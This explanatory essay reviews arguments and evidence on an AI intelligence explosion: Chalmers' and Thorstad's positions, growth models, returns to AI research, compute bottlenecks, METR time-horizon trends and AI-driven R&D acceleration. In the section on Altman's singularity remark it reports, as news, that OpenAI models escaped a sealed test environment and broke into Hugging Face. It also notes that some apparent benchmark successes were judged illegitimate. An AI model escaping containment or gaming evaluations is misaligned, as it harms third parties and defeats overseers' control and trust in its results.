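Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
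3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than most forecasts of a singularity. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or AI systems decide not to continue. He keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity.

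For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that we will eventually be able to simulate. He adds that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it too. For the second premise, he argues that we will probably build AI by a method we can extend. A more accurate simulation of a brain is no cleverer than the original, but engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

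The explosion depends on the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, until the 49th system is over 100 times as intelligent as the people. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, even infinitely many generations would get only about 21% beyond the starting point.

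Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the very early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Presumably, some of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

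Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, accepts that the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it. He also repeats a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, trains even better teachers and starts a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Good's reasoning has the same form, so that form isn't enough to establish his conclusion, which also depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

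### The equation behind the dispute

A simple equation makes this precise:

dI/dt = c × I^(1+a)

Here I is the AI's level of ability, dI/dt is how fast that level is rising, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. If a is 0, I grows exponentially. If a is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and on paper I becomes infinite at time

t = 1 / (a × c × I₀^a)

where I₀ is the starting level. With c at 0.1 a year, I₀ at 1 and a at 0.5, that takes 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 × 1) = 20 years. If a is below 0, growth is slower than exponential.

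| Years | a = −0.5 | a = 0 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

After five years, all three values are still between 1.5 and 1.8, so rough early measurements wouldn't tell us which curve we were on.

The dispute about the intelligence explosion is mostly about the value of *a*. Thorstad points out that exponential growth may not be fast enough to count as an explosion, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, *a* is about 1, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

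A real process would meet some limit first. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and their model had the population becoming infinite by 2026. There are now about eight billion people, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the number to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A positive value of a therefore means that growth is accelerating now, but we can't use it to predict how long that will continue.

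The value of a also depends on how we measure ability. If a score doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the same history can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. (Taking logarithms wouldn't remove the infinite point, though, because the logarithm would become infinite on the same date.) Economists partly avoid this problem by studying *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to reach the same level of ability. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard model of how it grows. Leaving out the computing power that experiments need, it is:

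dA/dt = θ × A^φ × L^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so a fixed team makes smaller percentage gains over time. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work.

With a fixed number of human researchers, a is φ − 1. But if AI does all the research, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, and a becomes φ + λ − 1.

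Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8. With human researchers, a is −0.6 and growth slows. With AI researchers, a is 0.2 and growth runs away, even though ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate. If φ were only 0.1, a would be −0.1, and growth would gradually slow even with fully automated research.

Researchers often report the *returns to research effort*, r = λ / (1 − φ). When growth is steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If φ is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when a is positive for fully automated research.

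### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a clear concept and that AI may approach the human level. He objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that sustained growth across many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who forecasts machines as far above us as we are above mice. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for something less extreme, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The hypothesis Thorstad disputes could be very improbable even if theirs is not.

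His best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out regardless of who is looking for them.

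This shows that φ is below 1, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper pointed out that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, as long as AI can do most useful work and the economy can keep adding AI workers. Another replied that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not a decisive obstacle.

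Thorstad's own example supports the first commenter. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. If the chips had designed their own successors, and this workforce had doubled whenever the number of transistors did, an r of 5 would have been more than enough for runaway growth.

The same numbers weaken part of Thorstad's case against Bostrom. Bostrom assumed that a constant amount of effort had kept Moore's law going, and Thorstad is right that this is false. But if λ is 1, correcting the mistake only lowers a from 1 to about 0.8.

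Thorstad's other, more serious objection to Bostrom is that intelligence may not grow in proportion to computing power. A chip in 2022 could have 33 million times as many transistors as one in 1972, but few people would call it 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. In each case, exponential increases in computing power led to only linear improvements.

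However, whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every 400 points a player gains multiply their odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Linear gains in ability could also be enough for an explosion if each extra point made AI research more productive by a large enough percentage.

Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt runaway growth. If AI could do nine-tenths of a process instantly but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Commenters on the forum reply that intelligent systems find ways around bottlenecks. For example, developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it. This is plausible for data but less so for building a power station. Still, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year,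 which Chan and colleagues would call an intelligence explosion.

Finally, Thorstad expects growth to run into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces dangerous amounts of heat. Chalmers accepts that physics imposes limits, but doubts that human brains are close to them. Recent research has mostly avoided the problem of chip-making by studying a *software-only* explosion, in which AI finds better ways to use existing chips. Software improvements are limited too, because a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can be made at most twice as fast.

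### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used historical data from three areas of AI research to estimate r. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held AI back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and the model is simplified. In an earlier survey of the evidence, Ege Erdil and colleagues also found it possible that returns are high enough for runaway growth, but Whitfill and Wu describe that evidence as imperfect and mixed.

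The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They cite Erdil's team, and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for the finding that software progress doesn't accelerate without help from AI, which means that φ is below 1. To estimate the effect of that help, they multiply three quantities:

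- **The returns to research effort, r.** They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.
- **The effect of efficiency on ability.** A tenfold increase in efficiency adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the units of the formula, this is 6.5.
- **The effect of ability on research.** This is the percentage by which one extra point on the index increases research effort, and almost nobody has measured it.

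The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so one extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. This calculation already allows for Thorstad's linear gains, since each tenfold increase in efficiency adds the same number of points.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its model Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but also that each point is becoming more valuable as models improve.

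The threshold of 15% depends on r, which is uncertain. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would be about 8%, and the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a lower estimate of progress in pretraining, 2.5-fold a year for the largest models. That would make r about 0.83 and raise the threshold to 18%. The evidence suggests that when they wrote, in September 2026, the loop was close to self-sustaining but not yet there. Chan and colleagues, writing that month, thought that newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

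### How much would scarce computing power matter?

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If a company has enough chips for only 100 experiments a month, replacing a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers might mainly increase the number of experiments waiting to be run.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during this time, and they estimated how much the companies increased their computing per employee in response. The measure of this response is called the elasticity of substitution.

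If this elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. An explosion is then possible if φ + λ is above 1, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce computing power limits the effect of adding researchers, however many there are. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, which would mean that even a fixed team of humans makes faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

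Their results conflict. Using total computing power for research, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so an explosion looks possible. They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, and counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

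Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu admit that the figure of −0.10 could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The figure of 2.58 fell to 0.89, on the other side of the line, when they calculated the price of computing differently, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar.

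The answer probably depends on how much small experiments can teach researchers about large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might find better ways to do this. But some algorithmic improvements only help large models. If most future improvements are like this, an AI company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms.

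Time and human labour could also slow the loop. A training run can take three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model without repeating the whole run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI that does more research per chip and AI that takes over more kinds of research task. When research needs every kind of task, taking over more of them is essential, because doubling the number of AI programmers may achieve little if they are all waiting for a person to decide what to build. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which an explosion is still possible if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

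### The loop without AGI, and AGI without the loop

Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument depends only on its ability to design machines. Chalmers shows that the argument works without a general concept of intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of the same ability and is connected with others that people care about, such as doing science. Self-improvement could in principle start well below the human level, although Chalmers doubts that less intelligent systems would be capable of it.

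A system that was good only at AI research could therefore start the loop without being AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every ability, because computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm works. Such a system might become superhuman at making AI training more efficient but remain mediocre at most paid work.

A narrow loop could also stall. If two necessary parts of training each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double the overall efficiency. But AI might discover an algorithm that lets models learn from far fewer examples, and the narrow loop would then produce much broader abilities.

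The loop doesn't require emergent capabilities either. In the growth equation, ability increases smoothly up to the point where it becomes infinite, and a long series of small improvements could make the feedback strong enough. Thorstad accepts that a few sudden leaps could in theory lead to superintelligence, but says nobody has yet shown why emergence makes this likely. A sudden new ability to write screenplays, for example, would not speed up AI research.

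AGI could also exist without setting off the loop. Shane Legg's Minimal AGI only has to do what people can typically do, and most people can't do AI research. Even an AGI that could do it might cost more to run than a human researcher, or *a* might be below 0.

Progress could become too fast for people to follow even if a were slightly negative and the equation had no infinite point. In the earlier example, φ is 0.1 and λ is 0.8, so a is −0.1. If computing power for experiments were not a bottleneck, replacing a thousand human researchers with a million equally good AI researchers would immediately make progress about 250 times faster (1,000^0.8 ≈ 251). Growth would then slow gradually. After efficiency had increased tenfold, it would still be growing at about 80% of its rate just after the switch.

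## Has AI progress so far been smooth or sudden?

If AI were heading for a sharp transition, or had started to improve itself in a feedback loop, measurements of its progress should show signs of it. So far they contain few clear jumps, but progress sped up in 2024 and again at Anthropic after October 2025. The second speed-up is probably mostly due to AI doing AI research.

### How often does technology jump?

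AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention suddenly takes it to 800, the gain of 200 would normally have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The researchers checked 38 technological trends, including the longest bridges, the tallest buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They found a sudden jump equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 of the trends, and one equal to at least 100 years in 15. Some of these jumps are doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%). The researchers had looked for trends that might contain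 jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

The most dramatic example is nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The survey's two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet entered in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results for the image-recognition contest.

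A jump can also come from steady progress that nobody was measuring. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of planes could have predicted the jump.

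### How long a task can AI do?

The best-known measure of AI progress over time is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers calculate it:

1. They pay skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks and record how long each one takes. For some tasks they have to estimate the time.
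2. They have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times each.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task for a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work by itself. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

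Almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a score that a computer can check, so METR describes them as much "cleaner" than real work. METR also compares the AI with someone new to a project, who would be slower than an experienced colleague.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates of how quickly the 50% horizon doubles. The last column converts them into yearly growth.

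| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Accelerating growth would produce shrinking doubling times like these. But the doubling times also depend on which tasks METR uses. With its earlier set, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. METR also tried fitting a hyperbolic curve to models released up to March 2025, but an ordinary exponential fitted much better.

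*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that once METR assumes an S-shaped curve, a model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. With this curve, solving a few more long tasks does produce a much longer horizon. However, the curve doesn't determine how many more tasks each new model solves or when developers release it, so a change in the doubling time is still informative.

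The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR had consistently timed people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

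By early 2026, the best models were almost too capable for the test to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had about 12. At a doubling time of 131 days, that increase should have taken more than five months, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of that trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. However, the estimate for Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

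AI Impacts' standard, by which three months is tiny, is a poor fit for AI. If the horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. For a ten-year discontinuity, a single model would have to jump from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a person over a million years. AI could transform the world without such a discontinuity, so measuring how many months a model is ahead of the trend is more useful.

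### When 50% isn't good enough

Few employers would accept an assistant who failed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026, which had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 1.5 hours at 80%. Huxiu reports a similar fall, from 12 hours to 70 minutes. If we extend the same S-shaped curve to higher success rates, the horizon falls much further:

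| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | About 27 minutes |
| 99% | About 44 seconds |

Only the first two figures are METR's. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a roughly constant time. An eightfold gap is three doublings, and at 131 days each, models would reach 80% reliability on 12-hour tasks about 13 months after reaching 50%. Even the 50% figure may be too high, because reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

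Real work seems even harder. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data on how AI agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimates that the best model in September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models, the gap is still 33-fold, and it grew between June and October.

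This is strong evidence that people shouldn't read METR's horizons as the length of job they can safely delegate. It is weaker evidence that AI progress is slow, partly because some real tasks may be impossible for any agent, an objection Naam addresses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, perhaps because the agent lacked access to a file it needed, the agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even a very capable agent could then have a very short 80% horizon.

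METR is trying to make its own tests more realistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

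### A change of slope in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows a speed-up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster that October. The 90% figure depends partly on the index's arbitrary scale, but the speed-up is unlikely to be just an effect of that scale, because METR's measure is in hours and sped up in the same year.

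Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. A new method can speed up progress without starting a feedback loop. For instance, after physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery.

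A clearer candidate for a jump is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Seven months is a long time in cybersecurity, where defenders may need it to repair their systems. But this lead is in only one area, and a sharp transition to AGI would require similar leads in many areas.

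### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 seem to have jumped. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

A steady rise in ability could produce the same result. Suppose that each month multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by the same amount. To get from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, the odds have to rise by about 61% a month, and the score would change as follows:

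| Date | Score if the odds rise steadily |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% |
| September 2025 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 26% |
| January 2026 | 48% |
| March 2026 | 70% |
| May 2026 | 86% |
| July 2026 | 94% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% |

In this example, the score rises by 22 points between January and March but by less than 4 points between July and September, although ability improves equally in both periods. Most of the problems are similarly difficult, so once models can solve a few, they can soon solve many. The score rises quickly as models reach that level of difficulty, much as the Atlantic record did once planes had enough range.

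The real scores were probably less regular, but Astra accounts for only part of the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol, already in use in July 2026, scored 83.0%. Astra's gain, from 83.0% to 97.6%, would take about four and a half months at the rate in the table. No one can calculate a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because Tier 4 had no trend before July 2025 to compare with.

Astra still has mid-range scores on other tests. 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks. 吴 also describes a prediction by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that AGI will blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to find the turning point, even afterwards.

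### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

"We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's Sam Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney disagree. In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they explain that a singularity in Vinge's sense requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. Today's models can't change their own parameters while running, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people have to start. Riemer and Peter also deny that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake us.

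Fixed parameters don't rule out a feedback loop. Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine and doesn't have to alter itself, so a model whose parameters never change could still do most of the work of building its successor. The loop also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, only AI that is good at AI research. Riemer and Peter's best point is that people still start and direct each round of improvement, but people's share of the work can shrink gradually, and researchers can measure that share.

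Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that Altman never defined the term, then tries several definitions himself:

- If a singularity means that technology is beyond human control, we aren't in one, because we could still switch AI off. A person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.
- If it means that people merge with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil has suggested, that clearly hasn't happened.
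- If it means that we can no longer see into the future, Marcus doubts that we have reached that point.
- If it means machines far beyond any human, as Good imagined, Marcus finds the idea laughable. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

Marcus is right that Altman's claim fails on all of these definitions. But those definitions describe a singularity that is well under way, and the early stages of one might look like ordinary rapid progress. It is more useful to ask whether AI has started to speed up AI research.

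### More code, or more progress?

AI companies have plenty of evidence that AI is doing more of their work, but much of it measures activity rather than results. Anthropic reported that Mythos had led its staff to merge eight times as much code into its projects. METR (2026) warns that this increase is hard to translate into research productivity. In a survey about Mythos Preview, only 4 of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it.

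OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI, too, didn't expect overall progress to speed up as much. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

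OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If a project needs both abilities, the weaker one will limit how much the stronger one helps.

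Experiments can measure the effect on results more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the pilot covers one small task with an easily measured result. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

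The most direct evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Williams cited. It found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025 and that the plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times.

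Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models fit a single step up at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on including models that Anthropic hasn't released.

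A twofold increase in progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If these are equally important and the number of experiments doesn't increase, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
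3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, which seems to confirm Cotra's estimate, but self-reports are a poor check on such an uncertain calculation. The estimate is very sensitive to the second step. If researchers contributed only 30% and experiments 70%, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take a 21-fold increase in researchers' output, compared with about sixfold if the shares were equal.

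Even if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it might not set off an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop that could cause one into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, this work increases the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first stage. They are weaker evidence for the second, because a twofold speed-up rules out only the strictest bottlenecks in computing power, and others could appear later. The third stage looks slightly stronger than before, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time. Davidson therefore thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he did before, but that an explosion afterwards is only somewhat more likely.

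### Exponential, faster than exponential, or a jump?

An acceleration can be easy to miss on a chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Todd's line looks straight, but revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

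This needn't mean that any company's growth was accelerating. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, but if both companies kept to their own rates, the total could never grow more than about 10-fold a year. The same could happen with AI capabilities if a fast-improving company or method gradually replaced a slower one.

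The opposite mistake is to see a jump in a trend that was already accelerating. The British steamship *Great Eastern*, completed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

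Three hypothetical futures for METR's time horizon show what smooth or sudden progress could look like. In the first, the horizon doubles every four months. In the second, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the third, the horizon immediately jumps eightfold and then doubles every four months.

| Months from now | Steady exponential | Faster than exponential | Jump, then exponential |
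|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 10 times | 64 times |
| 24 | 64 times | About 415 times | 512 times |
| 36 | 512 times | About 3.8 million times | 4,096 times |

A jump would be obvious within months if the test had enough difficult tasks to measure it. But after a year, the difference between 8 and 10 times is well within the uncertainty of METR's horizon estimates, so researchers couldn't yet tell exponential growth from something faster. After two years, the second and third futures look similar, and researchers could tell them apart only if they had measured the horizon along the way. The doubling time would have fallen below two months in the second future and returned to four months in the third.

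Measurements at Anthropic over the next year or so could help distinguish a feedback loop from a one-off boost. If the loop is getting stronger, progress should become much more than twice as fast as it was before October 2025, without a matching increase in the growth of computing power. If AI has only given researchers a one-off boost, progress should stay at about double the old rate, or slow down as the easier ideas run out.

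## Is AGI too unclear a concept to forecast?

Researchers can extend a trend in AI progress without defining AGI, but they need a definition to say when the trend will reach it. Some critics think the concept is too unclear for any such date to mean anything. They are mostly right when the term is left undefined, because people use it for things they expect to arrive decades apart. A forecaster can fix much of this by stating what would count as AGI, although people who agree on a definition still disagree about when AI will meet it.

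### The illusion of consensus

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume that they share a goal. The word AGI is familiar from news stories, research papers and advertisements, so hardly anyone asks what it means.

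Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* describes three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One uses "AGI" to mean o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means AI that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. If all three predicted "AGI by 2030", they would be making three different predictions, the first of which has already come true.

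The illusion can also make a survey misleading. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people when AGI will arrive but doesn't define it. Half have in mind a system they expect in 2028, and the other half have in mind a different system they expect in 2050. The average answer is 2039, a year that none of them predicted.

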